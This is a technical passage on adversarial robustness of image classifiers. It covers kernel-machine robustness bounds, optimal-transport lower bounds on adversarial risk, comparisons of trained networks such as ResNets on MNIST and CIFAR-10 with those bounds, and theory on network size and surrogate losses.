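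Readers who use the guarantee should compute the radius from the kernel distance, because the table of input radii for Gaussian, exponential and Laplacian kernels has $\delta$ (the paper's symbol for $\rho$) where it should have $\delta^2$. For a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and a feature radius of 0.485, the printed formula gives protection against shifts of up to 0.745, but the correct limit is 0.5.

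### Feature vectors that no input produces

With a Gaussian kernel, every input has a feature vector of length 1, because $k(x,x)=1$. The worst feature vector in the ball usually has a different length, so no input produces it. For example, when the adversary attacks $f_0$ at the point 1 with $\rho=0.485$, the worst feature vector has length 0.77. One cannot display such a vector as an image or use it to train a network, and finding a bad input still requires a search.

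The learner also defends against attacks that no real input can produce. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the worst real input lowers the margin of $f_0$ from 0.865 to 0.558, but the formula gives 0.227. At $\varepsilon=0.8$, the worst real margin is 0.239, so $f_0$ still makes no errors. The formula gives $-0.108$ at both points, so the upper bound on the error rate of $f_0$ is 1, although the true adversarial risk is 0.

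With a large enough ball, training on a convex loss returns the zero function. If two classes are equally large and $\rho$ is at least half the distance between their mean feature vectors, the feature-space adversary can make the means coincide. No function then has a positive average margin, so $f=0$ is the best choice. In the example, this happens once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.70, although the adversary cannot make the actual data points meet until $\varepsilon=1$. It happens at a much smaller $\varepsilon$ when the kernel is narrow compared with the gaps between data points. For $n$ points that are all far apart, half the distance between the means is about $1/\sqrt n$, so with 1,000 points a shift of 0.03 kernel widths is enough.

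In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) call the feature-space bound "often over-conservative" and describe input-space adversarial training of kernel machines as an open problem. Their experiments suggest that the bound can also be a poor guide to choosing a kernel, since narrower and less smooth kernels tended to be more robust even though they have a larger feature ball for a given $\varepsilon$.

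They propose penalizing the gradient of the score at each data point instead. For two labels, the logistic loss and a maximum-coordinate budget, they add $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1$ to each point's loss, along with the usual norm penalty. The problem is convex, and its solution combines kernel values with kernel derivatives. But a gradient describes the function only near the data point, so the result is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. For $f_0$ at $\varepsilon=0.5$, the gradient gives an overly optimistic worst margin of 0.729, compared with the true value of 0.558.

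Kernel machines did well in these tests even without adversarial training. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy when each pixel value could change by up to 40 on the 0 to 255 scale. An adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%, though its training probably allowed changes of only up to 8, as on FashionMNIST. Ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 12.5%, so the loss and tuning matter as well as the kernel.

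## Comparing trained models with the unrestricted optimum

If a network misclassifies 30% of a set of images under attack and the unrestricted optimum for those images is 20%, a better classifier could reduce the error by at most 10 percentage points. This comparison is valid only if both error rates are for the same problem. It is also of little use when the optimum is 0, as it usually is at the attack budgets people train for.

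### Rules for a fair comparison

Both risks have to be computed on the same data points, weighted the same way. If the network takes cropped or resized images as input, the transport problem should use the distances between those versions.

The budget, the distance and the scale of the pixel values must also match. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale can move the image a Euclidean distance of up to $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx1.74$, with pixels rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An adversary with a Euclidean budget of 1.74 can therefore make every change available to the maximum-coordinate adversary, as well as others. The optimum against this stronger adversary may be too high to serve as a lower bound for a network that faces only the weaker one.

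The 0-1 optimum is the right comparison for a trained model's error rate. The comparison is valid even though the optimum allows soft classifiers and the error rate is that of a hard one, because hard classifiers are a special case of soft ones. For a cross-entropy loss, the right comparison is the cross-entropy optimum or one of the looser bounds that follow from the 0-1 optimum.

The attack on the network should be as strong as possible, because an attack that misses the worst perturbations understates both the network's risk and its gap from the optimum. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. RobustBench uses it for its rankings, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation to date.

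Even AutoAttack can underestimate a network's worst-case loss. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) reports a training loss of 0.387 for a ResNet-50 trained on two classes of Fashion-MNIST with a Euclidean budget of 5.0, although the paper's optimum for this problem is 0.401. No network can have a loss below the optimum on the same images, so either the data differed or the attack missed some of the loss. The second explanation seems likely, since AutoAttack mainly tries to change the predicted label and need not find the highest cross-entropy. A measured risk below the optimum always means that something is wrong, so the optimum is a useful check on attacks.

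Truncation can make the gap look too large, because it can only lower the computed optimum.

### Training risk and test risk

The optimum on training images bounds the risk only for those images, so a network can reach it and still do badly on new ones. At a Euclidean budget of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, where the optimum is 0, a ResNet-18 trained by Bhagoji and colleagues in 2021 had an adversarial training loss of 0. Its test loss was about 1, and its accuracy on attacked test images was just above 50%. If this experiment used two classes, like their others, the network's test loss was worse than the 0.69 a classifier would get by always giving each class a probability of 0.5.

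On average, the optimum on a random sample is also at most the optimum for the distribution that produced it, by the same argument that compared small samples with a full data set. Let $\hat\mu_n$ be a sample of $n$ independent draws from $\mu$, and write $R_\varepsilon(f;\mu)$ and $R_\varepsilon^*(\mu)$ for the adversarial risk and the unrestricted optimum on $\mu$. For any fixed classifier $f$, the average of $R_\varepsilon(f;\hat\mu_n)$ over all possible samples is $R_\varepsilon(f;\mu)$. Hence

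$$\mathbb E\big[R_\varepsilon^*(\hat\mu_n)\big]=\mathbb E\Big[\inf_f R_\varepsilon(f;\hat\mu_n)\Big]\ \le\ \inf_f\,\mathbb E\big[R_\varepsilon(f;\hat\mu_n)\big]=R_\varepsilon^*(\mu).$$

In high dimensions, the sample optimum can be far below the population optimum. Suppose we take the two Gaussian classes from earlier, with means at $-1$ and 1, a standard deviation of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, and add 99 coordinates of pure noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. Under Euclidean distance, the population optimum stays at 0.31 because the noise helps neither the classifier nor the adversary. But two points from different classes are typically about 14 apart, and the adversary can only merge points within a distance of 1, so the sample optimum is 0 for any data set of practical size. Bhagoji and colleagues found the same effect in 2021 in experiments with Gaussian data. The two optima were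 close in 2 dimensions, but in 100 dimensions the sample optimum stayed at 0 for budgets at which the population optimum was positive.

A real learner also has to estimate the classes from the sample, which raises its risk further. In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues derived the lowest expected risk that any learning rule can reach from $n$ examples of two Gaussian classes with unknown means. For 100 dimensions, means about 1 from the origin and $\varepsilon=0.5$, this risk on new data is about 0.42 with 100 examples and 0.33 with 1,000. The population optimum is 0.31, and the sample optimum with 100 examples is 0.

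The results for handwritten digits are much better than this. Dai and colleagues computed the exact 0-1 optimum for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 on the full training set (about 6,000 images per class), 1,000 training images per class, and the test set (about 1,000 per class).

| Euclidean budget | Test set | 1,000 training images per class | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.45% |
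| 2.5 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 3.0 | 7.7% | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| 3.5 | 21.8% | 22.8% | 25.9% |
| 4.0 | 39.9% | 40.8% | – |

Six times as much data raises the optimum by about a quarter at a budget of 3.0. At a budget of 2.0, it more than doubles the optimum, which remains below half a percent.

A positive sample optimum does give a lower bound on the risk for new data, after a small correction. Replacing one of the $n$ data points changes the average 0-1 loss of every classifier by at most $1/n$, so it changes the sample optimum by at most $1/n$ too. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity strays from its mean, then gives

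$$R_\varepsilon^*(\mu)\ \ge\ R_\varepsilon^*(\hat\mu_n)-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the three digits at a budget of 3.5, the full training set has about 18,800 images, and the correction for 95% confidence is 0.009. If the images are independent draws from one source, no classifier has an adversarial risk below about 0.25 on new digits from that source. The inequality needs no assumptions about the shape of the classes, and it holds for the hard budget and for truncated optima. When the sample optimum is 0, however, it gives nothing.

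### Measured gaps

Three papers compare trained networks with the optimum on the same training images. All budgets below are Euclidean. The 2019 paper plots its optima as curves, so its rows show the budget above which adversarial training stopped converging.

| Study | Data set | Classes | Images per class | Budget | Loss | Optimum | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019 | MNIST, 3 and 7 | 2 | 2,000 | 3.8 | 0-1 | – | fails above this budget |
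| same | Fashion-MNIST, dress and sneaker | 2 | 2,000 | 4.8 | 0-1 | – | fails above this budget |
| same | CIFAR-10, cat and horse | 2 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 0-1 | 0 | fails above this budget |
| Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021 | MNIST, 3 and 7 | 2 | 5,000 | 3.0 | cross-entropy | about 0 | 0.106 |
| same | Fashion-MNIST, dress and sneaker | 2 | 5,000 | 4.6 | cross-entropy | 0.305 | 0.349 |
| same | Fashion-MNIST, dress and sneaker | 2 | 5,000 | 5.0 | cross-entropy | 0.401 | 0.451 |
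| Dai and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10, plane, bird and ship | 3 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 0-1 | near 0 | 0.57 |

The 2019 networks were a three-layer convolutional network for the first two data sets and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They had accuracies of 99.9% and 97% on clean images. Under attack, their risk exceeded the optimum even at budgets where training converged, and the gap grew with the budget. Since Bhagoji and colleagues measured the networks' risk with PGD, the true gaps may be larger.

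A classifier that ignores the image provides a baseline for these losses. With two classes, always answering 50/50 gives a cross-entropy of 0.693. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 5.0, the best possible improvement on this baseline is 0.292, and the trained ResNet-18 achieved 0.242, or 83% of it. At a budget of 4.6, it achieved 89%. With three equally sized classes, always giving the same answer has a 0-1 loss of 0.667, so the CIFAR-10 network in the last row had learned very little, although a nearly perfect classifier exists for its training set.

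In the 2021 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues also used the solution of the transport problem in training. They replaced the usual labels with the optimal classifier's probabilities, but kept the probability of the true label above a minimum. The training loss on Fashion-MNIST fell from 0.349 to 0.326 at a budget of 4.6, closing about half the gap, and from 0.451 to 0.419 at 5.0, closing almost two thirds. Test losses fell by similar amounts. This is some evidence that the unrestricted solution can help a restricted model, at least at budgets where many images from the two classes can meet.

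The gap was larger for the 0-1 loss than for cross-entropy, and it grew with the number of classes. For all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues could only place the optimum between a truncated lower bound and an upper bound. The trained networks' loss was well above even the upper bound, so truncation cannot explain the gap.

Dai and colleagues also looked at networks with certified robustness, meaning a proof that no attack within the budget can raise the error above a stated level. The best certified error on MNIST was 0.27 at a budget of 1.52 and 0.44 at 2.0. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.6 at 1.0 and 0.8 at 2.0. They compared these errors with an optimum of 0, although the optimum for MNIST at 2.0 must be slightly higher because the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone contribute about 0.001. This comparison is weaker than the ones in the table because a certificate gives only an upper bound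 on a network's risk, so the true risk may be much lower. Leaderboards also normally report certified error on test images, while the optimum refers to training images.

All these results are for networks that are now outdated. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust RobustBench model for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale classifies 75.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack and 93.6% without an attack. It is a WideResNet-94-16, far larger than any network in the table. The average over all 98 models in that category is 53.44%. Even the best model therefore misclassifies about a quarter of test images under attack, which raises the question of how much of this error is unavoidable.

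### Where the optimum leaves zero

The optimum on a finite sample is 0 if every two points with different labels are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. It becomes positive when $\varepsilon$ reaches half the distance between the closest two points with different labels, but it is small at first because one pair among $N$ equally weighted points adds only $1/N$ to the 0-1 risk.

Bhagoji and colleagues found in 2021 that the cross-entropy optimum becomes noticeable at a Euclidean budget of about 3.0 for the MNIST digits 3 and 7, with 5,000 images of each, and at about 4.0 for CIFAR-10 cats and horses. The optimum also depends on which classes are paired. Dai and colleagues solved every two-class problem and found high optima for only a few pairs, which were 4 vs. 9 and 7 vs. 9 on MNIST and bird vs. deer on CIFAR-10.

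Typical distances between images are consistent with these thresholds. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbour in another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class, so a typical image needs a budget of 4 to 5.5 before a perturbed copy of it can coincide with a perturbed image from another class. The usual Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

The optimum is also 0 at the usual maximum-coordinate budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Dai and colleagues report an optimum of 0 on CIFAR-10 for a Euclidean budget of 2.0. Changing each pixel value by at most 8 moves an image a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, so this weaker adversary cannot turn two differently labelled images into the same image. For cats and horses alone, Bhagoji and colleagues found in 2019 that the maximum-coordinate optimum stays at 0 up to a budget of about 51. For the two-class problems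 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it was almost always 0 until the budget reached half the pixel range.

An optimum of 0 means only that the sample can be separated. The nearest-neighbour classifier separates it, but it memorizes its training images and may do poorly on new ones. At the standard budgets, the benchmark therefore cannot show how much of the best model's 25% test error is unavoidable. It does rule out indistinguishable classes as the reason a network fails on its own training images at these budgets.

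This weakens García Trillos and colleagues' suggestions that the benchmark could help practitioners choose a budget without expensive training runs and that it may be fairly tight for networks with billions of parameters. A curve that stays at 0 gives practitioners no basis for choosing between small budgets, while the accuracy of real networks falls quickly over the same range. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports AutoAttack results for a small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD training, whose accuracy fell from 46.95% at a budget of 8 to 33.30% at 12, 22.29% at 16 and 11.48% at 32. The last figure is barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. As for tightness, much larger networks might come closer to the optimum on training data, but the table does not test this.

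### Larger budgets and more data

At larger budgets, the benchmark becomes informative for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Both have a range of budgets where the optimum is clearly positive and networks still learn something, and the two Fashion-MNIST rows with cross-entropy are in that range. CIFAR-10 seems to have no such range. In 2019, two-class training stopped converging above a budget of 1.5, and the optimum for the same two classes doesn't become noticeable until about 4.0. Newer networks may converge at larger budgets, but the limit would have to rise from 1.5 to about 4.0 for the benchmark to be informative.

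Larger budgets also make it less plausible that an attack leaves the true label unchanged. The optimum is positive only if the adversary can turn two images with different labels into the same image, and at least one of those labels then describes the result poorly. Unless the original images were ambiguous or mislabelled, the benchmark is therefore informative only at a budget that is arguably too large. Such a budget is acceptable for testing how well a training algorithm optimizes, but less so for deciding whether a network is safe to use.

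The bounds are also slow to compute. On the full CIFAR-10 training set at a Euclidean budget of 4.0, Dai and colleagues needed about 3 minutes to compute the bound using interactions between pairs of points and almost 3 hours using triples. The computation using sets of four did not finish within a day.

The second reply is that more data will bring the classes closer together. The MNIST figures support this for budgets at which the optimum is already positive, but the argument is much weaker for CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets. With $n$ images in each of two classes, there are $n^2$ pairs with different labels. If the data vary in $k$ effective dimensions, the share of these pairs closer than $r$ falls roughly like $r^k$, so the smallest distance shrinks like $n^{-2/k}$. For the optimum to become positive at a Euclidean budget of 0.5 instead of 4.0, that distance would have to shrink by a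 factor of 8. If $k$ were 20, this would take $8^{10}$ times as many images, or about a billion times as many. The estimate is crude, and a few near-duplicates with different labels could make the optimum positive much sooner, but those would mostly reveal labelling errors.

Data augmentation is an easier way to get more images. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, calculated optima for CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and for augmented versions of these data sets. They take the non-zero values as proof that even perfect training accuracy can be impossible under attack, which is correct at the budgets where the values are non-zero. But an optimum for augmented data is a lower bound on the risk for the augmented images, so the network being compared with it must also be tested on those images. The confidence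 bound above does not apply to augmented copies, because they are not independent draws from the original distribution.

### Limit theorems for the sample optimum

Kim and Kwon give a more detailed theory of sampling error for the 0-1 loss over all measurable classifiers. As in their uniqueness results, they replace the hard budget with a strictly convex cost of moving, such as the squared Euclidean distance. The cost must also be continuous and symmetric, grow faster than linearly, and satisfy a technical condition on its shape at large distances.

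Let $R_c^*$ be the optimum with this cost, and let $g_y(x)$ be the learner's guarantee for a point $x$ with label $y$, which now counts the adversary's moving cost in the learner's favour. If the optimal $g$ for the population is unique, then as $n$ grows

$$\sqrt n\,\Big(R_c^*(\hat\mu_n)-\mathbb E\big[R_c^*(\hat\mu_n)\big]\Big)\ \to\ \mathcal N\big(0,\ \operatorname{Var}_\mu[g_y(x)]\big)$$

in distribution. The sample optimum therefore varies from sample to sample like an ordinary average of the guarantees. If their standard deviation is 0.4, a sample of 1,000 points gives a standard error of about 0.013.

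For two classes with densities and connected supports, Kim and Kwon's uniqueness result shows that the guarantees are unique if the adversary leaves some mass unpaired. Otherwise they are unique only up to a constant shift between the classes. This shift would change the variance in the formula because a single sample determines both classes. In ordinary transport problems, the two samples are independent, so such shifts are harmless. With three or more classes, the theorem assumes uniqueness, which may be impossible to check.

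The theorem is centred on the average sample optimum, which can be far below the population optimum, as the Gaussian example with 100 dimensions showed for the hard budget. An error bar of 0.013 is then accurate for the average sample optimum but doesn't measure the distance to the population optimum. A second theorem is centred on the population optimum, but for data blurred by adding random noise to every input. It has the same form, with the blurred population's optimum in place of the average and blurred guarantees in the variance. It requires noise with a sufficiently smooth density, data without very heavy tails, class supports with negligible boundaries, and unique optimal guarantees for the blurred population. The result describes the optimum for noisy images, which may differ from the original one. A blurred sample is also a continuous distribution, so the linear program for finite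 data could only approximate its optimum.

Another theorem concerns the classifier that is optimal for the sample. Kim and Kwon show that its adversarial risk on the population exceeds the population optimum by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population, which is the average distance one must move mass to turn one into the other. If the data have a finite third moment, the expected excess is at most a constant times

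$$n^{-1/2}\ \ (d=1),\qquad n^{-1/2}\sqrt{\log(1+n)}\ \ (d=2),\qquad n^{-1/d}\ \ (d\ge3),$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions, halving this bound would take $2^{3072}$ times as much data. If the data are bounded and effectively fill fewer dimensions, a version of the theorem replaces $d$ with a number slightly above the effective dimension. At 20, halving the bound would take about a million times as much data. These are upper bounds on the excess, so real classifiers may learn much faster, but the theorem gives little reassurance at realistic sample sizes.

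### A small shift that halves the risk

Kim and Kwon exclude the hard budget because of an example with three equally weighted points, each with a different label, at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The adversary has a budget of 1, so it can move each point up to a distance of 1, measured as the sum of the horizontal and vertical differences. It can move all three points to the origin, the only location they can all reach. No classifier can then get more than a third of the mass right, so the optimum is 2/3.

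If the third point moves outwards to $(-1-s,0)$, with $s>0$, its distance from each of the other two is $2+s$, so it can no longer meet either of them. The first two can still meet, and the optimal risk drops by half to 1/3, however small $s$ is.

With a hard budget, the optimum is upper semicontinuous: it can be suddenly lower for data very close to a given distribution, but not suddenly higher. The optimum on a sample therefore need not approach the population optimum as the sample grows. Suppose one class is spread evenly along a vertical line segment and the other along an identical segment exactly $2\varepsilon$ to its right, under Euclidean distance. The adversary can move both segments onto the line halfway between them, so with equal class weights the population optimum is 1/2. In a random sample, no two points from different classes have exactly the same height, so every such pair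 is more than $2\varepsilon$ apart and the sample optimum is 0 for every sample size. With a slightly larger budget, the sample optimum approaches 1/2 as the sample grows.

In the example with three points, the jump is large because each point carries a third of the mass. Moving one image in a sample of 1,000 changes the 0-1 optimum by at most 0.001. A small change to a whole class can change it more, for instance if the images in that class come from a different camera or were compressed differently. Rounding errors can also matter. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 8, some pairs of images may differ by exactly 16 in their most different pixel value. The adversary can still merge such a pair, but a rounding error in the computed distance could exclude it. Comparing the distances as whole numbers avoids this error.

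The smooth cost removes the jump in this example, but it also changes the optimum. With a cost of $(d(x,x')/\varepsilon)^p$ and $p>1$, bringing two of the three points together has a cost of at least 2 for each unit of mass the adversary takes from both, and raises the learner's loss by 1. Merging all three has a cost of at least 3 and raises the loss by 2. The adversary does better by leaving the data alone, so the optimum is 0 both before and after the shift, for every such $p$. For a model that faces a hard budget of 1, the correct benchmark is still 2/3 or 1/3.

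## Finding out why a model falls short of the optimum

Closing the gap between a trained model and the unrestricted optimum may require a larger network, a different loss, longer training or more data. Splitting the gap into four parts can help identify which of these are needed.

Let $R$ be the adversarial 0-1 risk on the training set and $R^{\text{new}}$ the same risk on new data. Let $\hat g$ be the trained model, and let $g_s$ be the member of $\mathcal G$ with the lowest adversarial training loss, usually cross-entropy (or a member that comes very close to the lowest). Then

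$$R^{\text{new}}(\hat g)-R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal F)=\underbrace{R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal G)-R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal F)}_{\text{expressiveness}}+\underbrace{R(g_s)-R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal G)}_{\text{loss}}+\underbrace{R(\hat g)-R(g_s)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{R^{\text{new}}(\hat g)-R(\hat g)}_{\text{generalisation}},$$

where both optima refer to the training set. The expressiveness and loss gaps cannot be negative. The other two can, for instance when a run that stops early happens to make fewer errors than $g_s$. Nobody can compute $R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal G)$ or $g_s$ for a realistic network, so in practice one estimates the parts by experiment.

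### A family that is too small

The introduction's example has three equally weighted points at $-1$, 0 and 1, labelled A, B and A. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the unrestricted optimum is again 0, but a single threshold cannot do better than 1/3. The whole gap comes from the threshold's limited expressiveness, so changing the loss, training run or sample size cannot close it.

When a linear score is trained on these points with cross-entropy, the best fit gives A a probability of 2/3 everywhere. The adversarial loss settles at 0.637 from every starting point, with an error of 1/3. Allowing a second threshold reduces the error to 0, with cuts at $-0.5$ and $0.5$. To run the same test on a network, one enlarges it while keeping the data, loss and attack fixed, and checks whether the adversarial training error falls. A fall suggests that the smaller network could not represent a better solution,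 but does not prove it, because larger networks are often easier to train as well.

In the three-point example, the fixed-attack risk on the unmoved data is already 1/3, which proves that the model family causes the shortfall. Such a proof is rarely possible for networks, but it is easier to put an upper bound on the expressiveness gap, because any member of the family with low adversarial risk, however it was found, shows that the restricted optimum is at least that low.

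The Gaussian case that Bhagoji and colleagues solved in 2019 is the opposite extreme. Their theorem assumes two equally frequent classes, $y=\pm1$, with inputs distributed as $\mathcal N(y\mu,\Sigma)$. The adversary may add any vector in $\varepsilon B$, where $B$ is a closed, convex set that is symmetric about the origin and contains a small ball around it. Let $z^*$ be the vector that attains

$$\alpha^*=\min_{z\in\varepsilon B}\sqrt{(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)}.$$

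The lowest adversarial 0-1 risk of any measurable classifier is then $Q(\alpha^*)$, where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The linear classifier that predicts the sign of $w^\top x$, with $w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z^*)$, attains it whenever $\alpha^*>0$. The proof matches two bounds. Shifting the classes by $-z^*$ and $+z^*$ leaves two Gaussians on which no classifier has an error below $Q(\alpha^*)$, while a linear classifier has an adversarial error of

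$$Q\Big(\frac{w^\top\mu-\varepsilon\max_{z\in B}w^\top z}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\Big),$$

which equals $Q(\alpha^*)$ for the $w$ above.

Suppose there is one strong feature with a mean of 1 and 25 weak ones with a mean of 0.2, all independent with variance 1, and the adversary can change each feature by up to 0.2. The optimal attack erases the weak features, so $\alpha^*=0.8$ and the lowest possible adversarial error is 0.212. The linear classifier that is best on clean data, $w=\mu$, has a clean error of 0.079 and an adversarial error of 0.286, which is 0.074 above the optimum. Another linear classifier reaches the optimum, so a larger model family would not help close this gap.

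The theorem is about the distribution rather than a sample from it. In the earlier Gaussian example with 100 dimensions, the optimum on a sample of 1,000 points is almost certainly 0, while even the best linear classifier makes many errors on that sample. An expressiveness gap on the training set thus doesn't imply that a larger family would do better on new data, and in this example no larger family could.

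### How large a network needs to be

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a ReLU network with about $Nd$ nonzero weights (up to logarithmic factors) can reach zero adversarial training error on $N$ training points in $d$ dimensions. This holds for two well-separated classes when the perturbation budget is below a quarter of the guaranteed distance between them. For a data set the size of CIFAR-10, $Nd$ is about 150 million.

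Robustness on new data can require a much larger network than robustness on the training data. The proof constructs well-separated classes that a plane can divide perfectly, but on which every network has an adversarial test error above a fixed constant unless its number of weights is exponential in the data dimension $d$. It places a grid of points just above or just below a plane, in an arbitrary pattern, and labels each point by its side. The plane classifies every clean point correctly, but a tiny perturbation can move any of them across it. A robust classifier's boundary has to bend around the individual points, so the network must store the pattern. If points with different labels are at least 0.2 apart in a 20-dimensional unit cube, the grid has $5^{19}$ points, or about 19 trillion.

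The result also holds for other families whose VC dimension (the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way) grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters. If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, the required size is roughly exponential in $k$ instead of $d$. But the theorem covers a worst case, and the labels of photographs are presumably much less arbitrary than coin flips. It therefore can't show that a particular image classifier failed because it was too small.

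Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) refine the training-set result in *The Cost of Robustness*, with bounds that depend on $\rho$, the budget divided by half the smallest distance between points with different labels. When $\rho$ is very small, a robust network needs no more parameters than one that only memorizes the points, up to logarithmic factors. As $\rho$ grows, some data sets require a first hidden layer at least $\rho^2\min(N-1,d)$ units wide. On CIFAR-10 at the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5, $\rho$ is below 0.25, because the optimum is still 0 at a budget of 2.0. The lower bound on width is then at most 192, which is modest, but the sizes known to suffice are much larger.

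A different line of work connects size with smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider models with $p$ parameters fitted to $n$ noisy examples. If the average squared training error is below the noise level $\sigma^2$ by some amount $\delta$, then with high probability the model's Lipschitz constant (the most its output can change per unit of distance) is at least of order

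$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$. The law requires noisy labels, bounded parameters that affect the output smoothly, and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of a random input stays close to its average. High-dimensional Gaussians have this property.

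Bubeck and Sellke's law relates training error to steepness and does not directly cover adversarial test error. Nor does it apply to a model that stops fitting at the noise level. They compare the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, where robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million. The law suggests 1 to 10 million parameters, assuming an effective dimension of 15 to 150. They call this comparison highly speculative. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) removes the isoperimetry condition, but its lower bound is only of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor of $d$ inside the root.

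For classifiers, steepness is an awkward measure because multiplying every score by 10 makes a model 10 times steeper without changing any label. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use the average distance $S$ from an input to the decision boundary. They assume isoperimetry, a finite family (such as networks with quantized weights) and a lowest achievable risk above 0. If a model's training error is noticeably below that risk, $S$ is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ or $1/\sqrt d$, whichever is larger, where $p$ is the logarithm of the number of models in the family. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $S/\varepsilon$ of inputs are at least $\varepsilon$ from the boundary, so a small $S$ rules out high robustness. Robustness can still be low when $S$ is large, because a few very distant inputs can raise the average.

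### A training loss that favours the wrong model

Suppose label A has weight 0.5 at 1, and label B has weight 0.4 at $-1$ and 0.1 at 10, with $\varepsilon=0.5$. The unrestricted optimum is an adversarial error of 0. Linear classifiers can reach 0.1, since a threshold at 0 gets only the outlier at 10 wrong. But when a linear score $wx+b$ is trained with cross-entropy, the outlier adds so much loss at any nonzero slope that the lowest adversarial loss, $\ln2\approx0.693$, is at a score of 0 everywhere. That classifier gives every input the same label and has an error of 0.5. Of this total gap, 0.1 comes from the limited expressiveness of linear classifiers and 0.4 from the choice of loss.

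To test for a loss gap, one can continue training from the best cross-entropy model with a bounded loss, such as the margin loss $\min(1,\max(0,1-m/r))$, where $m$ is the margin and $r>0$ sets the width of the sloping part. If there is a loss gap, the adversarial error can fall while the adversarial cross-entropy rises. In the example, moving to the score $f(x)=x$ reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises the cross-entropy from 0.693 to 1.48. The margin loss isn't convex, so a failure to improve doesn't rule out a loss gap.

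Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives bounds on the adversarial error in terms of the training loss, or surrogate loss. The loss is a continuous, non-increasing function $\phi(m)$ of the margin that tends to 0 for large margins. For cross-entropy, $\phi(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$. Let $R_\phi(f)$ be the adversarial surrogate risk and $R_\phi^*$ its lowest value over all measurable scores. If the unrestricted 0-1 optimum is 0, then

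$$R(f)\le\frac{R_\phi(f)}{\phi(0)}.$$

An error under attack means that the margin is zero or negative somewhere in the ball, where the loss is at least $\phi(0)$. The adversarial error is therefore at most the adversarial loss multiplied by $1/\phi(0)$. For cross-entropy, this factor is $1/\ln2\approx1.44$, so an adversarial loss of 0.05 guarantees an adversarial error of at most 7.2%. This is the relevant bound for image training sets at the usual budgets, where the optimum is 0, but it requires the true worst-case loss, which an attack may underestimate.

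When the optimum is positive, the bound depends on the labels after an optimal attack. Let $\eta$ be the probability of label $+1$ at a perturbed location, and suppose it always differs from 1/2 by at least $\alpha$. Let $C(\eta)$ be the lowest expected loss at a location with that probability. If $C(\tfrac12-\alpha)<\phi(0)$, Frank proves that

$$R(f)-R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal F)\le\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*}{\phi(0)-C(\tfrac12-\alpha)}.$$

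For cross-entropy and $\alpha=1/4$, the factor is about 20, so a loss within 0.01 of the minimum guarantees an error within 0.20 of the optimum. On a finite data set, the label proportions at the meeting places in the cross-entropy solution give $\alpha$. If a single cat and a single dog of equal weight can meet only each other, they end up in equal proportions, which makes $\alpha$ zero and the bound useless for cross-entropy.

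The bound has to fail in such cases. In an example Frank discusses, both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and the model scores every input $1/n$ except the centre, which it scores $-1/n$. As $n$ grows, the adversarial cross-entropy approaches its minimum of $\ln2$. But the adversary can move every $+1$ input to the centre and keep every $-1$ input away from it, so the adversarial error is 1, while a constant answer has an error of 1/2. Every convex loss has this problem, because the average of $\phi(m)$ and $\phi(-m)$ is never below $\phi(0)$, so scores near zero are already optimal where the labels are tied. With the margin loss, the excess error is at most the excess loss for every distribution.

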